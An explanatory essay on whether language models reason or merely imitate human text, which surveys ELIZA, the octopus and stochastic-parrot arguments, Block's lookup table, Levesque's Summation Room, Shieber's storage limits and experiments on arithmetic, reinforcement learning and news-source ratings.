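# Whether language models can reproduce human talk without reasoning

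## What the claim says and how a language model comes to talk

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are neural networks that learn from an enormous body of human writing to predict how a text continues. These chatbots converse, explain and argue much as people do, and researchers disagree about what that shows. One view holds that imitating patterns in human writing is enough to produce such talk without reasoning. The opposing view holds that imitation this good requires reasoning, and that a system without it would make things up, revealing that it wasn't reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the field remains deeply divided on the related question of whether models understand what they read and write.

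A short exchange shows what the two sides disagree about. In the CBS News television interview *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (October 2023), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton typed a riddle into OpenAI's model GPT-4. In the riddle, the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. He wants every room to be white in two years and asks what to do. GPT-4 replied that the blue rooms needed repainting but the yellow ones did not, because they would fade to white in time. It added that painting the yellow rooms would waste resources.

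GPT-4's answer and explanation are both right, but it could have produced them in different ways. Its training text may have included a very similar riddle, and GPT-4 recalled the solution with the details swapped. Or the text may have included no such riddle but plenty about fading paint and wasted effort, which the model blended into a fitting answer. Or the model may have worked the answer out by taking each colour, carrying it forward two years and comparing the result with white. The words could be the same in every case, but changing the riddle should reveal the difference. If yellow takes three years to fade, the yellow rooms need paint after all. A system that worked out the original answer should get this one right too, while one that recalled it may well still say to wait.

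Hinton concluded that GPT-4 "definitely understands". But Business Today (2025) reported that GPT-4 later failed another of his simple riddles, which surprised him. Users then found that newer versions solved it. A single good explanation from a model is weak evidence about whether it understands.

GPT-4 is also an old model now. The leading models of late 2026 write out long reasoning before they answer, call search engines and other programs, and have transformed software engineering. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts.

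### Reasoning, retrieval, imitation and hallucination

Two pupils may both be able to write out correctly the usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction equals it. The proof supposes that some fraction p/q in lowest terms does equal it, so that p² = 2q², and shows that p and q must then both be even, which contradicts "lowest terms". When asked about the square root of 3, one pupil adapts the proof by replacing "even" with "divisible by 3". When asked about the square root of 4, the same pupil sees that the argument fails, because p² can be divisible by 4 when p is not, as when p = 2. This pupil is reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion through steps that depend on the content of the premises and would change if the premises changed. Other definitions require more, such as logical and systematic thought, but an examiner can test for reasoning in this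 sense.

The other pupil memorized the page. Asked about the square root of 4, this pupil either stops or replaces every 2 in the proof with 4, and so "proves" that 2 is not a fraction. The pupil's original proof was correct, but it came from retrieval, which means recalling or blending stored text without working out the answer. Retrieval is not a fault in itself, and nearly everyone uses it to say that seven eights are fifty-six.

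Imitation means producing text that resembles what people would have written, whatever the internal process. A trainee in a law office who drafts a letter in the firm's style is imitating, whether or not the trainee understands the law in it. Calling a model's reply an imitation therefore leaves open whether the model used reasoning or retrieval to produce it. Much of the disagreement comes from people taking "imitation" to mean "mere imitation".

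A hallucination is a fluent, confident statement that is false or unsupported by any information available to the speaker. For example, a passer-by might confidently give you directions to a street they have never heard of. Those directions are a hallucination even if they turn out to be right, because the passer-by had no basis for them. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, uses the term only for text that is factually incorrect, especially when a model invents people or facts.

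Telling the two pupils apart is an old problem, which the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) applied to machines. Professor Jefferson had objected that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that examiners already use an oral examination, the viva voce, to discover whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined one about a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner observes that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison, the witness answers that the phrase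 means a typical winter's day, not a special one. The examiner changes a detail in each question to see whether the answer changes accordingly. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up "an easy contrivance", a phrase he took to cover devices such as a recording of somebody reading a sonnet.

The viva works on people partly because an examiner knows roughly how much a person can memorise. Language models train on more text than anyone could read in several lifetimes (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). That text very probably includes Turing's dialogue. An examiner can no longer assume that a question is new to the model because it seems original.

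### Three claims that travel together

Someone who says that chatbots only imitate may mean that a system could talk fluently without reasoning. In principle, a lookup table that pairs every possible input with a ready-made reply would do this. The claim is about what is possible, so it can be true even if nobody builds the table.

The claim that present models actually talk that way is a separate one. Højer (2025) defends a version of this claim in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, arguing that models are statistical pattern matchers whose reasoning-like output reflects regularities in their training data, with no guarantee of logical consistency. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, gave Quanta Magazine a milder version. His working hypothesis is that models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is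 closer to pattern matching. These are empirical claims about particular machines, and the mere possibility of a talking lookup table gives them very little support.

The boldest claim is that, because talk without reasoning is possible, talk is no evidence of reasoning and weak evidence of a mind. I would expect most readers to go wrong at this inference if they thought the possibility settled the matter. Smoke is evidence of fire even though smoke without fire is possible.

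The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the probability of such talk from a system that reasons to its probability from a system that does not. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone starts at even odds and thinks a reasoning system would explain the paint riddle correctly nine times in ten and a non-reasoning one three times in ten. A correct explanation should then move that person to odds of 0.9 to 0.3, or three to one in favour of reasoning. Talk is no evidence only if the ratio is 1, meaning that systems without reasoning talk this well just as often as systems with it. That is a far stronger claim than that a system without reasoning could talk this well, and defending it requires facts about how models come to talk and how they behave when the question changes.

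A system might reason in the sense that the adaptable pupil does and yet experience nothing, so its talk can be decent evidence of reasoning but poor evidence of a mind. In the interview with CBS News, Hinton said that models understand but doubted that they were conscious. Some critics instead start from the premise that chatbots lack consciousness and understanding, and conclude that they merely simulate conversation. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) disputes this argument. Anyone who makes it needs separate grounds for the premise.

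### How a model is made

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then picks a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and any number below 0.44 yields "all". The program adds "all" to the text and runs the model again. Now "the" gets 0.77, so the probability of the continuation "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Real models generate whole essays this way, one token at a time, but they spread their probabilities over a vocabulary of some 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

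In pretraining, the model makes such guesses across trillions of tokens, most of them from web pages. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the tokens that came next more probable. The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true token, which is about 0.8 if the next token was "all" and about 2.5 if it was "that". The model keeps its average penalty low by matching how people continue their texts, so "imitation" describes this stage well. But to imitate, the network has to learn different things for different texts, such as the names of flowers to continue a list of them, or the answer to continue "The square root of 4 is".

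A language model that has only been pretrained is poor at conversation. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early OpenAI model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This didn't answer the request, but it was a sensible continuation of the text, because such requests often come in lists.

Developers fix this by training the model on demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses. The model learns to predict the response, token by token, given the instruction. The objective is still next-token prediction, so "imitation" still fits, but the model now imitates a helpful respondent instead of the web at large. According to Jurafsky and Martin, it may not matter much which tasks the demonstrations cover, because the model seems to pick up the general habit of following instructions.

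Developers usually also train the model on preferences. People or other models compare two responses, and the training makes the preferred one more probable. This also teaches the model what to avoid, which copying good examples cannot do directly. The preferred response can be false. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the preferred answer to whether ketchup is a smoothie says that Americans call all processed, bottled foods "smoothies".

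Reinforcement learning on checkable answers departs further from copying. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an unusually pure case, a model named R1-Zero. The Chinese developer DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and deliberately skipped demonstrations because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored. The model generated 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded correct final answers and a required layout, regardless of how the attempt reached its answer. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all keep to the layout, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then shifts probability from the wrong attempts towards the right ones. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6%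 to 77.9%. The attempts also grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach.

*Post-training*, a set of course slides by Mueller and Gao (2026), describes reinforcement learning as learning through experience rather than by copying training data. That is partly true of R1-Zero. The network that generated its attempts had already learned from human writing, so the reward selected among behaviors that imitation had made possible. Training for the finished model, R1, also reintroduced demonstrations, because R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. A reward for correct answers cannot distinguish sound reasoning from reasoning that reached the right answer by luck, so a model may learn to reason or may learn only to produce correct answers.

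The text before the answer is the model's written reasoning, also called a chain of thought. It began in 2022 as a prompting technique, when researchers found that models gave better answers if shown worked examples or asked to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to do this unprompted. The mechanism is still the same, because each token the model writes becomes part of the text it continues. Suppose the question is how many slices there are in two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 each. Once the model has written 32 and then 16, it only has to continue "32 + 16 =" instead of producing 48 directly from the question. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as imitation. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that models start by imitating people who think out loud and then refine the process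 into a form of reasoning, while Kambhampati suspects that they learn what the steps look like.

The last case, tool use, fits the word least. The model generates a command, such as a search query, as ordinary tokens, and a separate program runs it and pastes the result into the text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model that has to find what else, besides the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was originally designed for. The model searches and finds that the program is Front Row. It then searches for "Front Row", gets only a list of similar titles, and tries "Front Row (software)". The answer, keyboard function keys, comes from the page this search returns, regardless of what the model had stored in training. The part that might be reasoning is the model's second attempt at the search, though that might also be imitation of a person searching. Other systems attach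 software that checks the model's work. Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute both told Quanta Magazine that such software is one reason the best systems succeed, so a correct answer from one of them may be due as much to the checker as to the model.

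## The case that fluent talk needs no reasoning

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published a program called ELIZA that held typed conversations, most famously in the role of a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, changed "I" to "you" and "my" to "your", and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. Someone who typed "I am tired of my job" might get back "How long have you been tired of your job?" If ELIZA found no keyword, it used a phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

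ELIZA did not reason about what people typed, so whatever sense the conversation had came from the user. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call this tendency to read meaning into a program's output "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. They also discuss an objection from the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who point out that the impression of talking to someone soon wears off with ELIZA but lasts with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that models can lose accuracy as a conversation goes on, and that smoother talk might only strengthen the same illusion.

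Smoother talk than ELIZA's might also need no reasoning, but something still has to produce it. Freire and colleagues recount that Descartes thought a machine could utter particular words in response to particular prompts, but could never arrange words to suit the endless variety of situations people face. ELIZA fits his description well. If asked whether the square root of 4 is a fraction, it could only have replied with a stock phrase. ELIZA therefore shows that a very simple program can seem to converse for a few minutes. It is harder to explain how language models could talk sensibly on nearly any subject without reasoning.

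### The octopus

The best-known attempt to make this case is a story about an octopus in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. (NLU is natural language understanding.) The paper defines meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to convey by it, which is something outside language. To understand is to recover i from e. If someone asks you to open the window, for example, the intent concerns the physical window, not the word "window". A system that learns only from text is given many expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller argue that it cannot learn the pairs.

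In the story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through a cable on the sea bed. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then the octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

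At first A notices nothing, because most of the messages are small talk and the octopus has heard plenty of that. Next A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. But B used to answer similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that, and A is satisfied because she reads a meaning into it. Finally a bear attacks, and A begs for a way to make a weapon from some sticks she has. The octopus can't connect "stick" or "bear" to anything, and it has no useful reply.

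Bender and Koller also use the bear example to predict that a system's ignorance of meaning will sooner or later show in its behaviour. They tried A's plea on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and got no help from it. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no pure language model could do the sum.

That prediction failed within the year. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported arithmetic tests of GPT-3, which had only been through pretraining. After seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit additions. Memorized sums can't explain much of this, because the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. In some of the wrong answers, the model had failed to carry a 1, a typical mistake for someone who is adding.

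Bender and Koller had chosen the sum because they counted arithmetic as part of the world outside language, which a reader has to map words onto. Their defenders must therefore explain GPT-3's success by saying either that it learned some meaning from text, which would make the octopus argument wrong about what text can teach, or that it learned to add without any meaning, which would show that adding doesn't need any.

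The question about fending off a bear with sticks no longer tests for much. The octopus had only two castaways to learn from, so its failure mostly shows how little information the cable carried. Current chatbots have plenty to say about bears and sticks because people have written a great deal about both, so a correct answer may just be retrieval.

### The parrot

A year after the octopus came the slogan. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. It does this according to the probabilities with which they combine, but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by probabilities.)

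"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" bases its case on how people communicate. A speaker has something to convey, and a listener builds a partial model of the speaker and their shared knowledge to fill in what was left unsaid. Readers do this with any text, even a stranger's, and can't easily stop. When a language model produces the text, a reader is still interpreting it but no speaker has something to convey, so the paper argues that the coherence the reader finds is "in the eye of the beholder".

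This is a persuasive account of readers, and ELIZA supports it. But Bender, Gebru and colleagues also argue that a model's text doesn't draw on "any model of the world", because training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That doesn't follow, because we can't tell from the training data alone what internal structure a network developed to predict it. Researchers can look inside the network to find out.

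In May 2026 Bender said that the phrase "stochastic parrot" is a description and not an empirical hypothesis. Read that way, the phrase describes how people make such systems, out of linguistic form and with no communicative intent in the process, so no exam result can count against it. But it then also gives no reason to expect a model to fail any particular question.

Bender has not always stayed within that limit. In her lecture slides, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (2024), she writes of chatbots used as search tools, "When the output is correct, this is just by chance". She can hardly mean chance in the ordinary sense, since she goes on to call a chatbot that is right 95% of the time arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time. A fairer reading is that the system is trained to produce plausible text, so its true and false answers come from the same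 process. This describes models fairly well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

### From "no meaning" to "no reasoning"

Bender's argument is about meaning, so someone could accept all of it and still hold that models reason. If all blickets are daxes and no daxes are wugs, then no blickets are wugs, and you can see this without knowing what the words refer to. If "no daxes" is changed to "all daxes", the conclusion becomes that all blickets are wugs. The adaptable pupil did this kind of reasoning with square roots, and the octopus could learn to do it if the castaways argued in syllogisms.

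The argument from "no meaning" to "no reasoning" requires the premise that nobody can reason with words whose reference they don't know. This is plausible for some problems. Whether a stone will stay lashed to a stick depends on how stones and sticks behave, and someone who knew only the words would have to rely on what other people had written about them. But the premise is false for algebra and formal logic, where the notation is useful because people can work with it without thinking about what it stands for. Bender and Koller distinguished meaning from reasoning. They wrote that solving the bear problem requires an accurate mapping from words to things, and added in a parenthesis that it also requires reasoning and creative problem solving.

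John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), an earlier thought experiment similar to the octopus, leaves the same gap. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that come in. People outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole room understands. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook, leave the room and still not understand. Whoever is right, Searle did not need to say much about what is in the rulebook. It could be a lookup table. But if it contains a procedure for working out answers to questions its writers never foresaw, the man who follows it is carrying out steps of reasoning, even though he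 doesn't know what they are about.

### The model as a fixed map

Højer addresses reasoning directly by asking what kind of mathematical object a language model is. After training, the model is a fixed function that takes a context x, the text so far up to a maximum of L tokens, and returns next-token probabilities. Mathematicians call a function from a present state to a distribution over what comes next a Markov kernel, and Højer writes the model's as κ(· | x). The distribution depends only on the present state. For example, if the most likely token after "The cat" is "sat", and the program always picks the most likely token, then starting from "The cat" leads to the same text as starting from "The cat sat".

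Nothing in pretraining requires κ to treat two logically equivalent contexts alike, or to make a conclusion probable whenever its premises are present. Højer therefore argues that when a model does behave logically, "the logic of the data" is the only logic it has. He would replace the word "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalizing from a sample. He also proposes measures of how stable a model's predictions are under changes that preserve the logic.

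This description is too broad, because it fits any system with a finite context, whether or not the system reasons. A program that adds two numbers of limited length by the method children learn at school, printing one digit at a time, is a Markov kernel because it gives the correct next digit a probability of 1 and every other digit 0. A theorem prover with bounded input is also a Markov kernel, and so is a logician who reads a page, writes one more word on it and forgets everything before reading the page again.

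The description leaves out how the system gets from the context to the probabilities. The system can't look them up, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible contexts of only 20 tokens, and almost none of these appear in training data of some 10¹³ tokens. It has to compute each set of probabilities when it needs them, using far fewer learned numbers than there are possible contexts. That computation might blend remembered phrases, or it might add numbers by carrying digits. Højer partly concedes the point, writing that the implicit nature of the kernel "is not insignificant" because it obscures the kernel's structure. He also accepts that a model can compute more when it writes out its working.

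His other observation, that next-token training doesn't guarantee logical consistency, is correct, but schooling doesn't guarantee it in people either. The pupil who adapted the proof for the square root of 3 also learned from examples, and we can't infer from that what the pupil now does with a new problem.

### Epistemia and the news outlets

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) uses nearly the same mathematics. It describes text generation as a random walk on a graph whose nodes are tokens and whose edges carry learned probabilities. On this account, a conclusion is just the place where the walk stops, and nothing inside the system distinguishes true continuations from false ones, only likely ones from unlikely ones. This argument has the same problem as Højer's, in a sharper form. The probabilities depend on the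 whole context, so the network recomputes the graph at every step, and any reasoning would happen in that computation.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues then compare human judgment with a model's in seven stages and find a "fault line" at each. On their account, people start from perception, have goals, think in terms of causes, notice their own uncertainty and have something to lose by being wrong, whereas models have text and correlations. They call the result "epistemia", a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluation, so that a user gets an answer that nobody has judged. They say this condition persists even when the answers are right.

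They draw some of the distinctions between humans and LLMs too confidently. They write, "Humans can refrain from judging; LLMs must predict". A model does have to output tokens, but the tokens can be "I don't know". They reply that such words are linguistic constructions and don't reflect an inner signal of doubt. The random-walk picture cannot establish that factual claim about the inside of a network.

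The experiments behind the term are more informative. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) collected the homepages of 2,302 English-language news sites. NewsGuard, an agency whose staff rate news sources, had judged 1,196 of them reliable and 1,106 unreliable. The researchers told Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 to rate each outlet solely from the text of its homepage and to list the words that had determined the rating. Depending on the model, they agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They agreed less often on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini rated a third of those unreliable.

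The researchers then gave the models only the web address, without the page. Gemini's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.85 to 0.78, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. GPT-4o mini's answers probably depended mostly on the outlets' reputations. If so, the words it listed as decisive may have had little effect on those answers.

This is decent evidence of retrieval, but not proof. A page and its owner's reputation usually suggest the same rating, so a model could get similar scores by using the page when it has one and the name when it doesn't. Anyone who knows the newspapers could also do well from their names alone. A better test would put a conspiracy site's homepage under a respected site's address and check whether the rating matches the page or the address.

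In a smaller trial with 71 outlets, Loru and colleagues gave Gemini and GPT-4o mini tools for opening pages and searching the web. Gemini examined individual articles for 21% of the outlets and GPT-4o mini for 33%, and each searched the web for fewer than a quarter. The prompt told the models to rely on those tools "as fallback", which may explain why they used them so little.

MindBlog's *The illusion of judgment in LLMs* (2025) quotes the summary of the published version, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), which compares six models with human raters and concludes that models "may rely on lexical associations and statistical priors rather than contextual reasoning". Quattrociocchi makes a stronger claim in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), where he discusses a comparison of six models with 50 people. He lists steps people take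 to assess a headline, such as checking it against what they know and asking whether it could have happened, and states that models "cannot carry out these steps". His evidence is that people's justifications referred to facts, earlier events and experience, while the models' reflected patterns of language. Justifications are a weak guide to how either people or models reach a judgment, since people are often wrong about why they judged as they did.

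### Explanations that sound like a mechanic's

Explanations look more like reasoning than anything else chatbots produce. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, compare them with abduction, which is inference from an effect to a likely cause. You come home to a wet lawn and suppose that it rained. A more careful person would also think of the sprinkler and ask which explanation fits the facts better. Floridi and colleagues hold that models neither infer causes nor compare explanations in this way, and that a stochastic process produces text that only looks like abduction.

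Floridi and colleagues imagine a user asking a language model why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery, then thickened engine oil, and finishes, "Based on your description, the battery is the most likely explanation", although the user never gave a description. The answer sounds like a mechanic weighing two possibilities. The researchers call its last sentence a typical conversational move, which the model has learned from people who end their explanations that way.

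The example shows what imitation without reasoning would look like, but not that models generally work this way, and the replies to objections don't quite establish that either. To explain why models sometimes beat people at reasoning tests, Floridi and colleagues say that a model may have been trained on many similar problems, like a student who has seen enough worked solutions to handle another in the same format. The model would then fail if the problem were changed slightly. That is a fair hypothesis, but it could be offered after any success unless someone checks the model's training data or tests it on a changed problem. They also write that successive GPT models added nothing extraordinary beyond scale and broader data, which leaves out the reinforcement learning on checkable answers that developers have used since 2024.

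They concede more about causal reasoning than they seem to intend. They write that people who see smoke infer a real fire, whereas a model predicts the word "fire". Yet they grant that a model asked for a possible cause of smoke will name fire, having learned the causal relation from language, and that this is often enough to mimic causal reasoning. They also grant that models recombine learned knowledge in new ways, but they would rather call this statistical inference than rudimentary reasoning, so some of the dispute is about what to call it.

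### Fluency without thought in people

Damage towards the back of the brain's language areas can cause fluent aphasia, in which speech keeps its rhythm and much of its grammar but contains so many wrong or invented words that it conveys very little. The speaker may not notice. So the brain can keep producing fluent sentences even when they make little sense. However, listeners usually notice quite soon, and the speaker's thinking may be less impaired than their speech. Some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and play chess.

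Confabulation, in which a person sincerely gives a false account, is closer to what critics suspect of chatbots. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a man whose surgeons had cut the connection between the halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. They showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene to the right half. When they asked him to pick matching pictures, he chose a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. Although the left half had not seen the snow scene, he explained at once that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

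His explanation was fluent, confident and false, but it took some reasoning. He didn't know the real cause, so he worked out a link from the claw to the shovel by way of a dirty shed. The case is therefore a poor example of talk without reasoning, though it is a good reason to distrust a speaker's account of its own workings.

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) separate two abilities. Formal linguistic competence is command of a language's rules and patterns, such as making a verb agree with a subject many words earlier. Functional linguistic competence is using language to get things done, which takes reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and a sense of what other people think. Brain scans support the division, because the regions that respond to sentences respond little when the same person does sums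 or logic puzzles. Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had largely mastered formal competence but were still inconsistent at functional tasks, and they warned against assuming that a model that uses language well also thinks well.

Their verdict on functional tasks concerned models that are now old, but their warning against being impressed by fluency alone still holds. It applies less to answers that are also correct, because on their own account a right answer to the paint riddle draws on functional competence. The evidence from brain anatomy also doesn't carry over to language models. People can lose speech and keep logic because different brain tissue handles each, whereas a language model has a single network that is pretrained to predict the answers to sums as well as the ends of sentences.

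## The case that imitating a reasoner well requires reasoning

René Descartes thought that conversation would always distinguish a machine from a person. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he imagined a machine that looked and moved just like a person. He wrote that it might cry out when someone touched it in one place and ask what they wanted when they touched it in another, but it could never answer sensibly whatever people said to it.

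Descartes argued that human reason is a "universal instrument" that works in any situation, while a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each thing it does. Nobody, he thought, could fit enough of these into one machine to cover every situation in life. The gap in this argument is its assumption that each action needs its own parts. That was true of the machines Descartes knew, such as clocks and moving statues. But five years later Blaise Pascal began work on a calculator that used the same wheels to add different numbers, including ones he had never thought of.

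People who hold that good imitation requires reasoning start from the two ways a machine could answer sensibly whatever people say. It could store a reply for every occasion, or it could work its replies out, as Pascal's calculator worked out sums. If nothing could store that many replies, the machine must be working them out.

### The machine that looks everything up

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber traces the idea of a talking lookup table to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. They objected that a machine with a big enough dictionary of ready-made responses would pass Turing's test, though few people would call that thinking.

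The philosopher Ned Block (1981) described such a machine in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Suppose a judge will exchange typed messages with the machine for an hour. Two people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which the second speaker's lines make sense. To give the machine a consistent character, they keep only replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line from one of them.

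Block wrote that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Jones's games are no evidence that he is good at chess.

The lookup table is a harder case than the pupil who memorized one proof, because changing the question doesn't expose it. If the judge changes the riddle so that yellow paint takes three years to fade instead of one, the table has a correct entry for that version too. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it. But he wrote that if people gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own rather than its programmers'.

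### Counting the entries

The table's weakness is its size. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible messages of 100 words. Most of these are gibberish, so a fairer count would include only plausible English. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word, which is equivalent to about 32 equally likely choices for each word. That still leaves 32¹⁰⁰ messages, or roughly 10¹⁵⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block's own count for an hour's conversation was 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

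Block replied that this didn't matter, because he only needed the machine to be logically possible. He was arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. That defends his conclusion well, but someone who wants to know how an actual chatbot produces its answers can rule out any explanation that requires more storage than the universe could hold.

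Levesque makes the same point with a task simple enough to analyse completely. In his *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), a person who can't add sits in a "Summation Room". People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person must use a book to produce the totals and pass them back out.

Book A is a lookup table. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, then the section for the second, and so on until they reach an entry that gives the total. This person isn't adding, but Book A would need (10¹⁰)²⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, entries. A book with 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque put at about the limit of what anyone could build in 2009, would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of having an entry for a random list.

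Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and instructions for using it. The person starts with the rightmost column, adds its twenty digits one at a time, writes down the last digit of the result and carries the rest into the next column. Levesque's procedure takes 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries, instead of one lookup in a table of 10²⁰⁰. Levesque says that someone who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition and don't know that the marks are numbers.

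Book B also uses a lookup table, so whether a person is adding depends on how they use the table. Levesque imagines other books that work with two digits at a time, or even ten, and counts using them as addition too. These methods all break a problem that is too big to look up into smaller ones that can be looked up, and then combine the results. They also extend easily to longer lists, which Book A can't do. Levesque says that a person who had only memorized the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would not know how to add, because nothing they had memorized would show them what to do with a third number.

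Levesque aims this argument at Searle, who claimed that a man could memorize the rulebook of the Chinese Room and still not understand Chinese. He answers that this depends on the book, because nobody can memorize a book like A, and anyone who memorizes a book like B acquires the skill. He thinks open-ended conversation would be even harder to fake than adding twenty numbers, since it is far more complex.

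The last step, from addition to conversation, is the weak one. Conversation may be more complex than addition and still be easier to get through by shortcuts. A sum has only one right answer, so a shortcut that gets a single digit wrong fails, whereas listeners would accept thousands of replies to a remark about someone's weekend, including "That sounds nice". The comparison is better where the talk has a right answer, as in a proof, a diagnosis or the paint riddle.

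### How long a lookup table could keep talking

Shieber set out to show that quite a short conversation could reveal whether a machine was just looking up its replies, which Block's argument had seemed to show no conversation of any length could do. He assumed that the universe could store one bit in every cube whose sides are the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, below which physicists don't expect anything to store information. That gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. The number of possible conversations doubles with each bit of conversation, so a table of that size can cover only about 670 bits. At five bits per word, that is around 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. If he had underestimated the universe's storage by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the table would still cover only about 800 words.

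Shieber needs another step, because a machine can get through one conversation by storing only that conversation. The judge has to infer from a few conversations how the machine would do in all the others. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a partly red board. If three quarters of many darts land on red, then red probably covers more than half the board. Likewise, a machine that can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations has about a 1 in 500 chance of doing well in at least three quarters of 100 randomly chosen ones. With 1,000 conversations, the chance is about 1 in 10²⁷.

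Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) also accounts for the speed of light in its later calculations. A store as big as the universe would be useless in conversation because replies would take billions of years to arrive. With that limit, the longest conversation a lookup table could sustain is about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of one terabit per cubic centimetre could sustain 5.6 seconds of conversation, or about 19 words.

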